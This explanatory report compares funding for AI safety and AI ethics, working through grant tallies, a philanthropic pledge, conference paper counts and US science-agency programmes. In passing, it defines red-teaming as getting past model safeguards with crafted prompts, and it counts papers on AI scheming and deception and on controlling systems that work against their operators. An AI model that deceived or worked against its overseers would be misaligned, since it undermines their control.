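# How Large Is the Funding Gap Between AI Safety and AI Ethics?

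## What the claim says and what must be decided before counting

AI safety and AI ethics are two fields of research and advocacy that try to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. AI safety deals with risks from highly capable systems, namely misalignment (a system pursues goals its makers did not intend), misuse, and loss of control, up to human extinction. AI ethics deals with harms AI systems do to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, and decisions nobody is accountable for. Members of the two fields have argued for years about which gets more money.

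The funding gap is the ratio or difference between yearly funding for AI safety and for AI ethics. Its size depends on the counting rule, meaning the choice of which work, funders, years and kinds of payment to include. No published work appears to total both fields using the same method, so any ratio needs to be reported with its counting rule.

### Two fields and a disputed border

An AI ethics project often measures how a system already in use treats different groups of people. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) name a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues as one of the field's early works. That study found that a health algorithm in use referred too few Black patients for care. An AI safety project is more likely to study a language model in the laboratory and test what someone could make it do. In red-teaming, for example, researchers try to get past the model's safeguards with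 specially written prompts, so that the developer can fix the weaknesses they find.

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, calls the difference between the fields mostly one of emphasis. Their names don't describe that difference well. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* that the concern for future generations behind much AI safety work is itself an ethical position, and that discrimination by police software is a safety issue for the people it affects.

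Four subjects cause most of the difficulty in classifying work as AI safety or AI ethics. One is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, note that it addresses the same opacity as research on transparency, which belongs to AI ethics. Silva and Oduro divide interpretability work by purpose. They count work that seeks general insight into how models reason as safety, even when it studies a toy model, and work on explanations for the people a decision affects as ethics. A different division could change their count considerably, because about a third of the safety papers in it are on interpretability.

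They split privacy in a similar way, counting methods that let a model learn without exposing personal data as ethics and attacks that extract training data from a large language model as safety, though both concern the same leak. Misinformation usually goes under ethics, where Häggström puts it, but a propaganda campaign run with a capable model is also misuse, which is part of AI safety.

Robustness, whether a system keeps working under noise or attack, is even harder to classify. Roytburg and Miller include it in safety. Silva and Oduro count it as safety only for language models and AI agents, and put the robustness of narrow image-recognition models in a separate class for reliability. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a company has reason to pay for robustness whether or not it cares about safety, because a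 system that noise can break is a bad product.

### The claim and the reply

Timnit Gebru made an early form of the claim in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, an essay Wired published in November 2022. Gebru is a computer scientist who, by her own account, lost her job at Google over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out, with evidence and reason, how to benefit others as much as possible, and many of them have concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe is the most pressing problem. Gebru wrote that "research priorities follow the funding" and argued that billionaires in or near the movement had used their money to set the direction of AI research, at the expense of marginalized groups. She pointed to the $1 billion that Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and others committed to OpenAI in 2015,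 the $704 million that Anthropic had raised, and $100,000 in best-paper awards at a single safety workshop.

Gebru's essay gives no figure for AI ethics, so it contains no ratio. The two largest sums she cites went to companies that build AI models. Both companies describe their purpose as safe AI, but counting only the cost of their safety researchers would give a small fraction of those sums.

Silva and Oduro restated the claim in November 2026, writing that AI safety has overshadowed AI ethics and shifted the attention of governments "through political and monetary influence". They classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that safety overtook ethics in publications in 2025, but they did not measure money. Their closest support for the claim about monetary influence is earlier work by Ahmed and colleagues, who described AI safety as a community with overlapping funding networks.

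Bristow and colleagues report that people in AI ethics complain that money and talent going to existential risk are diverted from work on pressing social harms. People in AI safety, they add, sometimes dispute that any imbalance exists. A fuller version of this reply is that counting foundation grants misses most AI ethics work, which is done in universities and companies.

The evidence for the reply is thin. In *Closing the Gap*, the newsletter writer bradleclerc describes AI ethics money as coming in smaller amounts from universities, government agencies and progressive foundations, with no dominant funder, but does not add it up. In Times Higher Education's *Academic minds ‘vital’ as fears grow over ‘out of control’ AI*, the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz worries that big technology companies are paying for more and more AI ethics research. Her concern is independence, but if she is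 right, AI ethics also receives company money that no foundation's grant list would show.

Counting university research can raise the total for AI safety as well as AI ethics. The 2020 forum post argues that academic work on robustness, transparency and even parts of algorithmic fairness should count towards AI safety. It estimates that this work contributes at least as much, to the nearest order of magnitude, as the safety groups linked to effective altruism, even after discounting each unit of it by 80%. Several readers replied that the discount should be larger. Anyone who accepts the argument has to decide how to count fairness research that both fields can claim.

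### Whether a gap does harm

Even if AI safety receives more money than AI ethics, it does not follow that AI ethics receives less than it otherwise would. Häggström explains that if two neighbouring fields draw on a fixed pool of money, any increase for one is a loss for the other. But interest in one field may lead people to take the whole subject more seriously, in which case the pool grows and the other field may gain too. He considers this an open empirical question. Among other evidence, he cites a 2023 experiment by Friedrich in which people who were first introduced to AI safety concerns gave more support to work on AI ethics problems. The experiment measured opinion, and funders may behave differently.

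Whether AI safety funding takes money from AI ethics depends largely on what the funder would otherwise do with it. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, and AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of grantmakers. If it spent less on AI safety, the money might well go to global health or farm animal welfare. Competition is more likely inside a research council with one budget for AI, or a university department with one post to fill. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes the two fields as struggling over scarce funding and public attention, but the size of the funding gap does not show how much they compete for money.

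### What a counter has to decide

The result probably depends most on how broadly each field is defined. A broader definition raises a field's total, as when ethics includes copyright or AI's environmental impact. The definition of safety seems less settled than that of ethics. Roytburg and Miller, who define safety broadly, found nearly equal numbers of safety papers (2,874) and ethics papers (2,959). Silva and Oduro later looked up many of the same papers in their own dataset, where they had classified 81% of the ethics papers as ethics but only 27% of the safety papers as safety. They had put most of the remaining safety papers under reliability or general machine learning. Funding totals would presumably shift in the same way if someone sorted grants by these two definitions.

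The counter must also decide which kinds of activity to include. Counting only research leaves out a good deal of AI safety spending, because safety funders also pay for training courses, career changes and student groups. If these count for safety, they must also count for AI ethics, where much of the training takes place in ordinary university teaching and nobody prices it separately. Including advocacy raises both totals. For ethics, it adds civil rights organizations that work on AI among several other subjects, and the counter has to guess what share of their budgets to include.

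The ratio depends on which funders the count includes. Counting only foundations favours AI safety. Adding public research money and university budgets should shift the ratio towards AI ethics, although some of that money supports safety too. Company spending could move the ratio either way, depending on whether the count includes whole companies, only their safety teams, or those teams plus the staff who work on fairness and privacy.

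A count must also distinguish commitments from payments. A commitment is money that a funder has promised, often for several years, while a payment is money paid out in a given year. In January 2021 Open Philanthropy made a five-year grant to the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a much-used tally of safety grants, gives the amount as $11 million. Counting commitments puts the whole $11 million in 2021 and nothing in the next four years, whereas spreading the grant evenly puts $2.2 million in each of the five years.

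Open Philanthropy's own figure for the grant is a little higher, at $11,955,246, or about $2.4 million a year. It says it updated the amount in April 2024, and McAleese first published in 2023, which may explain the difference. The annual figure is the total divided by five, but the actual instalments may not have been equal.

If an AI ethics centre received $2.4 million every year through one-year grants, counting commitments would put CHAI ahead by five to one in 2021 and show it with no funding in the next four years. Counting yearly payments would show the two centres with equal funding in all five years. Foundations make multi-year grants for AI ethics too, so the same rule has to apply to both fields. When a field's funding is growing, commitments exceed payments, so counting commitments currently favours AI safety. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecasts that Coefficient Giving's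 safety grants will rise from about $400 million in 2025 to $1 billion in 2026.

The CHAI grant is also easy to count twice, because Good Ventures lists it again, for the same amount, in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, whose money Open Philanthropy directed. Anyone who merges the two organizations' databases without checking for duplicates will record about $24 million.

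Regranting, in which one funder passes on money it has received from another, creates the same problem on a larger scale. About half the income of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, came from Open Philanthropy, and McAleese subtracts that money before adding the two funders' totals. Public programmes can also include money from other funders. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy. Counting such money twice inflates the safety total, although the *Bulletin*'s compiler thinks the overlaps among its own funders do not change the overall picture much.

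The last decision is which period to count, since a single year can be unusual. The Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave an estimated $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022 and shut down that November when the exchange went bankrupt. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, received $665 million in cryptocurrency. McAleese leaves this gift out of the yearly chart. It is about twice what Open Philanthropy had spent on AI safety since 2017, so including it would greatly change the total for 2021. Averaging over several years smooths out such events, but it also hides recent growth. In Silva and Oduro's data, ethics papers outnumber safety papers by almost two to one over six years, even though safety papers lead in the final year.

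### Where the records are

A count of AI safety funding can start with the eleven funders covered by the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. One of them, Coefficient Giving, supplied more than two thirds of the money they gave in 2025. Coefficient Giving and some of the others publish lists of their grants. The lists are incomplete, and the *Bulletin*'s compiler could not find out how much Coefficient Giving had awarded in unpublished grants. Still, one can count a large part of the philanthropic total in a few days.

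AI ethics has no comparable starting point, because its money comes from many bodies that do not label it as AI ethics funding. In 2022 UK Research and Innovation, the British government's main research funder, announced £117 million for centres that train doctoral students in AI. "Responsible and trustworthy AI" was one of several priorities, alongside health, agriculture and defence, and its description covers systems that are safe and reliable as well as systems that people can understand and investigate. Anyone dividing this money between safety and ethics would have to read the individual doctoral projects, some of which would fit both fields. A total drawn from public grant lists is therefore likely to miss more ethics funding than safety funding, and to make the gap look wider than it is.

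Research papers present the opposite difficulty. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took their AI ethics papers from the complete proceedings of two conferences, including the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, so they assembled the safety papers from an earlier survey, the output of 35 laboratories and the work of individual authors.

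## Counting grants from foundations and donors

People have counted AI safety spending since at least 2017, when the Centre for Effective Altruism put that year's total at about $9 million. Anyone estimating the total for AI ethics has to work from announcements and press reports.

### McAleese's count of safety grants

In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, Stephen McAleese starts from the public grant lists of Open Philanthropy and several other funds. One of these funds, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), mainly gives away the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. McAleese keeps the grants that aim to reduce risks from advanced AI and adds them up by year, counting the full value of a multi-year grant in the year it was awarded. He subtracts the Open Philanthropy money that went to the Long-Term Future Fund, which came to $3.1 million in 2023.

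Some funds also require an estimate of how much they gave to AI safety. The Long-Term Future Fund pays for work on other catastrophic risks, such as pandemics, so McAleese assumes that about two thirds of the $6.67 million it granted in 2023 went to AI safety.

For 2023, he counts about $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from SFF and $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. His 2024 figures, added in January 2025, are $63.6 million, $13.2 million and $4 million respectively. Including every other source he could find, his 2024 total is $111.2 million. About $23 million of that came from the US National Science Foundation and AI companies' grant programmes, which leaves roughly $88 million from foundations and donors.

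These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they cover only AI safety. McAleese excluded fairness, privacy, disinformation and ethics because he considers research on existential risk more neglected and more important. Measuring the funding gap would require a comparable total for AI ethics.

### Three figures for one funder's year

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has since reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

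Coefficient Giving's figure for 2024 is 2.6 times McAleese's $63.6 million. Part of the difference is probably scope. Coefficient Giving's total covers "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", and fieldbuilding includes bringing new people into the field and training them. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the technical AI safety team alone gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. McAleese's figure lies between that team's 2024 grants and the wider total. He included some fieldbuilding, since his examples for 2023 contain a grant for a training programme, but he may have left out much of the $122 million that came from outside the technical team in 2024.

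Timing may explain some of the rest. McAleese finished his update in January 2025, and a foundation can publish a grant months after awarding it, or never. Neither source gives enough detail to separate the effect of timing from that of scope. Multi-year grants probably explain little, because both counts appear to include the full amount of a grant when it is awarded. The subtraction for the Long-Term Future Fund is also far too small to explain a $104 million difference.

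The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* later tried the same exercise for 2025, using Coefficient Giving's public list, and got about $400 million, more than the funder's own figure of $351 million. The total includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, so some of the extra money may have nothing to do with AI. The list also looks incomplete. It had 226 grants for the year, but Coefficient Giving reports more than 200 from its technical team alone, which would leave very few for all its other AI work.

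Coefficient Giving's own figure is probably the better measure of the total committed, since the organization knows about its unpublished grants. But nobody outside it can check which grants the figure includes.

The figure for 2026 needs more caution. In March, the chief executive wrote that AI giving might not increase dramatically this year. Much of the money also covers later years. Coefficient Giving describes a grant of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and one of $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Together they add more than $138 million to the 2026 commitments, but only about $58 million a year if the instalments are equal. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for a new alignment organization called Resolution, has no stated period.

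### Other safety funders

The table gives the *Bulletin*'s figures for the other main funders of AI safety. Most of them are estimates.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | Mostly directs other donors' money; the compiler doubled its growth from January to June |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | Middle of an announced range of $20–40M |
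| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | From a job advertisement |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | No published total for 2026 |
| Manifund | $6M | $6M | Passes on some money from other funds |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Includes work outside AI safety |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20M | Shares donors with SFF and Coefficient Giving |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $4M | Receives grants from Coefficient Giving |

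Including Coefficient Giving and two small funds, the *Bulletin*'s figures add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Using Coefficient Giving's own number instead of the *Bulletin*'s estimate lowers the 2025 total to about $500 million. The overlaps would lower both totals, but nobody has worked out by how much.

The table is missing some funders. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offers around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. Macroscopic is a partner in it, so part of that money may already be in the table. The table also omits the Future of Life Institute, although McAleese put its grants at about $5 million in 2024.

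The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company OpenAI, is the most difficult funder to classify. At the end of 2025 it held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and share rights, but its grants that year came to only about $41 million, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Its grants have grown quickly since. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same tax filing, reports that the foundation approved $1 billion in commitments in the past eight months and has paid out several hundred million of that.

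That billion covers far more than AI risk. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor writes that the foundation planned to invest at least that much within a year in life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. The foundation has also promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for AI resilience, but without a timetable, so a yearly figure can't be calculated.

The foundation's AI resilience programme is the one that matters for the funding gap. Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI*, around June 2026, that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants under the programme. It covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Model safety belongs to AI safety, while harm to young people who use chatbots is closer to AI ethics. Biosecurity and cybersecurity work counts as AI safety where it protects against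 misuse of AI, but the foundation also wants to prepare for natural outbreaks.

Zaremba does not say how much goes to each of the four parts. If the split were equal, the part on young people would get about $33 million, yet the *Bulletin* treats the whole programme as AI safety. A count should include biosecurity grants from both the OpenAI Foundation and Coefficient Giving, or from neither. Coefficient Giving reports its biosecurity grants separately from its AI grants, at $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026.

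### Grants for AI ethics

The largest pledge that might count as AI ethics is Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million commitment that ten American foundations launched in October 2025. The members include the Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Mozilla foundations and the Omidyar Network. According to the MacArthur Foundation, they will give the money partly through their own programmes and partly through a pooled fund.

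Much of what the pledge covers lies outside AI ethics. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) reported that each member must make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, the arts, work and security. A foundation could meet this requirement by funding only work on AI in schools. Democracy and security are closest to AI ethics. The MacArthur Foundation's description of security includes holding companies to high standards when they automate credit and lending decisions, a common subject in AI ethics.

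The first pooled grants give some idea of the mix. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026), published in May, divides the money into $8 million for a first group of organizations and $10 million for a later open call. Nine named organizations received $500,000 each. Four of them work mainly on accountability, rights or harms to particular groups:

- the AI Now Institute
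- the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded
- the Center for Democracy and Technology
- TechEquity, which campaigns on economic harms from the technology industry

Other grantees work further from AI ethics. Kinfolk Tech works on art and collective memory, the Pulitzer Center helps journalists report on AI, and Student Defense is writing guidance for colleges. Another $3 million will pay for AI Civics, a programme of community discussions in libraries led by the research institute Data & Society. Of the $7.5 million in grants that the announcement itemizes, $2 million went to the four AI ethics organizations described earlier. Counting AI Civics as AI ethics would raise that total to $5 million.

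The open call was less focused on AI ethics. In September, Humanity AI (2026) invited US nonprofits to apply for the $10 million, but only for projects on education, labor and the economy, or the humanities and arts, which left out democracy and security. These pooled grants are a small part of the $500 million pledge, and bradleclerc points out that the members' individual commitments are not public. The share of the pledge that will reach AI ethics is therefore unknown.

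Earlier grants for AI ethics were much smaller. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023) describes the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, a joint project of MIT and Harvard that received $26 million from 2017 to 2022, or $4 million to $5 million a year. DAIR started with $3.7 million from five funders. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in facial recognition and other AI systems, had received at least $1.9 million. The largest amount was $30 million, which the Knight Foundation announced in 2023 for a new institute for technology ethics at Georgetown University.

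Between 2019 and 2023, the Ford and MacArthur foundations made at least eleven grants, totaling about $6.8 million, to DAIR, the Algorithmic Justice League and AI for the People. Some ran for three or five years. Coefficient Giving's latest grant to Redwood Research is ten times as large as all eleven combined. Redwood is one of the best-funded safety groups, so the comparison exaggerates the typical difference, but the AI ethics field seems to have received no private grant that large.

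The Chronicle of Philanthropy also reported that foundations had committed "hundreds of millions" to ethical AI. It used the term to include projects that apply AI to good causes as well as research on AI's harms, so the figure isn't a total for AI ethics.

Grants for putting AI to use are easy to count as AI ethics funding by mistake. In July 2025 the Gates Foundation, the Ballmer Group and others announced $1 billion over 15 years, or about $67 million a year, for AI tools to help public defenders, parole officers and social workers. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes another $50 million for 163 local nonprofits exploring what AI could do for them. Counting both as AI ethics funding would more than double Humanity AI's $100 million a year, but little of the added money pays for research on the harms of AI.

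### The ratios

Humanity AI's pledge is $100 million a year if spread evenly over five years. The table compares this with several totals for AI safety. The last column counts only half of the pledge as AI ethics funding. That share is a guess, included to show how much the size of the gap depends on it.

| AI safety funding | Ratio if the whole pledge counts | Ratio if half counts |
|---|---|---|
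| Coefficient Giving's technical team, 2025: $157M | 1.6 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025: $351M | 3.5 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| All funders in the *Bulletin*, 2025: about $500M | 5 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026: over $1B | 10 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| All funders in the *Bulletin*, 2026: about $1.8B | 18 to 1 | 36 to 1 |

AI safety has more funding in every row. The two rows for Coefficient Giving's whole AI programme are the easiest to defend because they use figures the funders published, but each compares one funder with one coalition. The rows for 2025 also overstate AI ethics funding in one respect, because Humanity AI can't have paid out anything like $100 million that year. It began only in October and made its first pooled grants in 2026.

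A common error is to compare a multi-year pledge with a single year of grants, which makes AI ethics look better funded than AI safety. bradleclerc describes Humanity AI's $500 million as about four times what Open Philanthropy spends on AI safety in a year, and mentions that the pledge runs for five years but doesn't divide it by five. Humanity AI's pledge comes to $100 million a year, and bradleclerc puts Open Philanthropy's 2025 grants at a little over $130 million, so AI safety leads by 1.3 to 1. With Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million, the lead is 3.5 to 1.

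The same error would have put AI ethics ahead in 2023. In November of that year, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on the present harms of AI, but did not say over how many years they would spend it. McAleese's figures for the three main safety funders add up to about $80 million for the year. The 2023 pledge and Humanity AI's may also include some of the same money, so adding them together could count it twice.

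Comparing Coefficient Giving's $1 billion with only the $18 million in Humanity AI's pooled fund overstates the gap. The resulting ratio of 56 to 1 leaves out everything the ten foundations give through their own programmes.

Even the 10 to 1 ratio for 2026 mixes annual and multi-year figures, since it divides the Humanity AI pledge by five but counts Coefficient Giving's multi-year grants in full. The grants to Redwood and Epoch pay out about 42% of their value per year. If the whole $1 billion were paid out at that rate, it would come to about $420 million a year, and the ratio would be roughly 4 to 1. Instalments from earlier grants would raise the ratio, as would a large number of one-year grants. The true ratio of payments is probably between 4 to 1 and 10 to 1, if the whole pledge counts as AI ethics and the foundations pay it evenly.

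All of these ratios leave out foundations that fund AI ethics but don't belong to Humanity AI, such as the Knight, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations. Nobody has added up what these foundations give. If their combined grants equaled what Humanity AI has pledged, every ratio in the table would fall by half.

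## Counting university research

People who say AI ethics is the larger field usually have universities in mind, where fairness and accountability have been research subjects for years. University accounts can't settle the question, because universities don't label their research money as safety or ethics. A computer science professor's salary comes out of a general budget, and the same professor may work on fairness one year and language models the next. Doctoral students may be funded to study a subject as broad as machine learning, and a large grant can pay for a dozen papers, two of them about bias.

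Published papers are the best available substitute for funding data, because anyone can sort them by title and abstract. A paper count measures output, so estimating funding from it requires knowing roughly what a paper costs. The count also includes papers by company staff.

### Papers from ten conferences

The most recent count, by Silva and Oduro, covers 69,290 papers from the main tracks of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML, cover machine learning or AI in general, and three cover language processing. The other three are the ethics conferences FAccT, AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society) and the much smaller EAAMO. The count excludes workshops, journals, preprints and company reports.

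A language model read each title and abstract and chose one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability, or general machine learning. Instructed to keep doubtful cases, it identified 5,202 possible ethics papers and 3,172 possible safety papers. A related model with longer instructions then reviewed these papers and judged how central ethics or safety was to each. Dropping the papers where it was peripheral left 4,226 on ethics and 2,182 on safety.

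Ethics papers outnumbered safety papers 1.9 to 1 over the six years because of their lead in the early years. In 2020 there were 318 ethics papers and 34 safety papers. The number of safety papers rose to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025, when there were 1,213 ethics papers. Ethics papers remained roughly 5% to 7% of all accepted papers while the conferences nearly tripled in size.

To check the labels, Silva and Oduro had a model from another company sort samples of the papers again. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper in 98% of cases. They agreed on whether the concern was central in 85% of cases, but most papers pass that test, so the models would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was only 0.46. One of the two researchers reviewed all 131 disagreements by hand and sided with the original label in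 73% of them.

Errors of this size hardly matter when one field has twice as many papers as the other. But in 2025 safety led by only 69 papers out of 2,495, and slightly different instructions to the model might have reversed that lead. Safety's growth from 34 papers to 1,282 is much too large to be a sorting error.

Counting only FAccT, the best-known ethics conference, greatly understates the amount of ethics research. FAccT published 835 papers in the six years, with the annual number rising from 70 in 2020 to 206 in 2025. Even if all of them were about AI ethics, they would make up only a fifth of the ethics papers. The three ethics conferences together account for about a third, and the rest appeared at the general machine learning and language conferences. Comparing FAccT's 206 papers with the 1,282 safety papers of 2025 would put safety ahead by 6 to 1, in a year when the two fields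 produced about the same number of papers. Leaving out the ethics conferences altogether also puts safety ahead, by 1,255 papers to 836.

Counting papers at the ten conferences leaves out some safety and ethics research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that some ethics research appears in law, governance and philosophy venues, and that new safety research often comes out first as preprints and blog posts. The count probably understates ethics research at universities, since law and philosophy are university subjects, while many of the safety preprints come from companies and nonprofits.

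### How scope changes the answer

Taken literally, the counterclaim is about fairness and accountability, which are only part of AI ethics. Silva and Oduro put 1,778 papers under fairness and discrimination, 194 under accountability and transparency, and 178 under auditing. That makes 2,150 papers in six years, almost as many as the 2,182 on safety, so the lead of AI ethics comes from its other subjects.

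The largest of these is privacy and surveillance, with 976 papers, all but 27 of them on privacy. At NeurIPS and ICML, privacy accounts for almost half of the ethics papers. Someone who thinks of AI ethics as the study of discrimination and unaccountable decisions may not want to count technical work on protecting training data. Without the 976 papers, ethics' lead over the six years falls from 1.9:1 to about 1.5:1.

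A strict definition of safety has a far greater effect. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers have as their main subject the risks that feature most in public warnings about AI:

- 14 on scheming and deception by AI systems
- 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities
- 2 on control, meaning ways to keep a system in check even if it works against its operators
- 1 on biological risk

If AI safety means only these, ethics leads by about 150 to 1, but that definition is surely too strict. The model assigned each paper one main subject, and almost three quarters of the safety papers are on interpretability, red-teaming or alignment training (teaching a model to behave as its developers intend). Many researchers work on these methods because they fear a catastrophe, but the same methods make ordinary chatbots better behaved, and an abstract often doesn't show which purpose the researcher had.

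Roytburg and Miller define safety more broadly and used a different procedure. In 2025, they began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, this time including workshops and demonstrations. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model remove the irrelevant ones. A paper counts as purely safety if all its matches are from the safety list, and as mixed if it has matches from both lists. This left 2,874 purely safety papers, 2,959 purely ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. Counting all the mixed papers toward either field would give that field a lead of about 1.2 to 1.

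In a test on papers of known type, the keywords caught 91% of the safety papers but 80% of the ethics papers. Adjusting both totals for the missed papers would put ethics ahead by about 1.2 to 1. But the databases that Roytburg and Miller used did not yet include the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML. Those two conferences supplied 43% of the 2025 papers in Silva and Oduro's collection, and safety grew most that year, so adding them would presumably raise safety's share.

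Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also counted nearly equal numbers of ethics papers (1,770) and safety papers (1,780), but these counts don't measure the size of the fields. They had complete proceedings for ethics but had to choose where to look for safety papers, and a longer list of laboratories would have raised the safety count.

The study aimed to compare the subjects of ethics and safety papers. The ethics papers dealt most often with discrimination, exclusion and toxic content, and the safety papers with badly specified or badly tested systems. Both sets of papers covered interpretability, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance, so grants on those subjects are the most likely to be counted as either safety or ethics funding.

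### From papers to money

If a safety paper and an ethics paper cost the same, safety received 1.06 times as much funding as ethics in 2025. If a safety paper costs three times as much, a factor chosen only for illustration, the ratio is 3.2 to 1. The table applies both assumptions to several of the counts above.

| Papers counted | Equal cost per paper | Safety paper costs three times as much |
|---|---|---|
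| Silva and Oduro, 2025 | Safety 1.06 to 1 | Safety 3.2 to 1 |
| The same, without privacy | Safety 1.4 to 1 | Safety 4 to 1 |
| Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 | Ethics 1.9 to 1 | Safety 1.5 to 1 |
| Roytburg and Miller, without mixed papers | Ethics 1.03 to 1 | Safety 2.9 to 1 |
| Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025, only the 28 papers on catastrophic risks as safety | Ethics 150 to 1 | Ethics 50 to 1 |

The second row assumes that privacy made up 22% of ethics papers in 2025, which was about its usual share.

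Safety and ethics papers probably differ in average cost, but it isn't clear which cost more. In Silva and Oduro's data, 38% of safety papers examine the internals of a model, compared with 2% of ethics papers, and examining a large model takes expensive hardware. About 10% of ethics papers study people, compared with 1% of safety papers, and recruiting and interviewing people takes staff time. Nobody appears to have published the cost per paper in either field.

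The closest evidence comes from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which has run grant programmes for both AI safety and AI ethics. In 2022, NSF announced up to $9.5 million for 13 projects on fairness in AI, or about $730,000 each. The first awards in its safety programme came to $10.9 million for 11 projects, according to NSF, or about $990,000 each. A safety project cost about 1.4 times as much as a fairness project. If both kinds produced the same number of papers, safety would be ahead by about 1.4 to 1 in 2025.

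Part of the difference may come from the rules of the two programmes. Applicants for fairness grants could ask NSF for $600,000 to $1 million over at most three years. The safety programme allowed up to $1.5 million over four years, so the yearly amounts may have differed less than the totals.

### Public grant programmes

In 2019, Amazon announced that it and NSF would each commit up to $10 million over three years to the fairness programme. Anyone counting this funding can easily miss Amazon's share, because the award amounts behind NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* cover only NSF's. The programme also left out part of what Silva and Oduro count as ethics. NSF advised applicants working on differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting what a dataset reveals about any one person, to apply to its cybersecurity programme instead.

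NSF's safety programme, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million over two fiscal years, of which Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million. Excluding private partners' contributions, NSF's planned funding was about $7.5 million a year for safety and $3.3 million a year for fairness, a ratio of 2.3 to 1, although the programmes ran in different years.

This ratio depends on NSF's broad definition of safety. Of the first 11 projects, only two are clearly about generative AI, one led by Harvard and one by UCLA. The others include work on self-driving cars, home robots and power grids, which Silva and Oduro would probably class as reliability. NSF also excluded research on defending systems against attackers, which covers much of red-teaming. If only the two generative AI projects counted as safety, and the later awards had the same mix, NSF's safety funding would come to about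 $1.4 million a year, and its fairness funding would be 2.4 times as large.

Both programmes are now closed to applications, and some of the ethics money that NSF promised may never have reached researchers. Eos reported that in April 2025 NSF cancelled hundreds of grants on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation. NSF's director wrote that projects whose impact was limited to groups defined by protected characteristics did not fit the agency's priorities. Much fairness research could fit that description.

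Indianapolis Business Journal's *Federal science cuts roil university labs* reported more than 380 cancelled grants at that point, including projects on detecting deepfakes and one on using AI to reduce bias in medical information. The latter may be the University of Connecticut project Bias Reduction in Medical Information, which was among the 2022 fairness awards. A count of commitments would still include every cancelled grant in full, while a count of payments would include only what NSF had paid before the cancellation. It is unknown how much of the cancelled money was for AI ethics.

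New US government funding is going to AI safety subjects. NSF's *AI Forge* describes a joint programme with DARPA, the US military's research agency, on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. The programme's purpose is national security, but all three subjects belong to AI safety when the research concerns highly capable systems.

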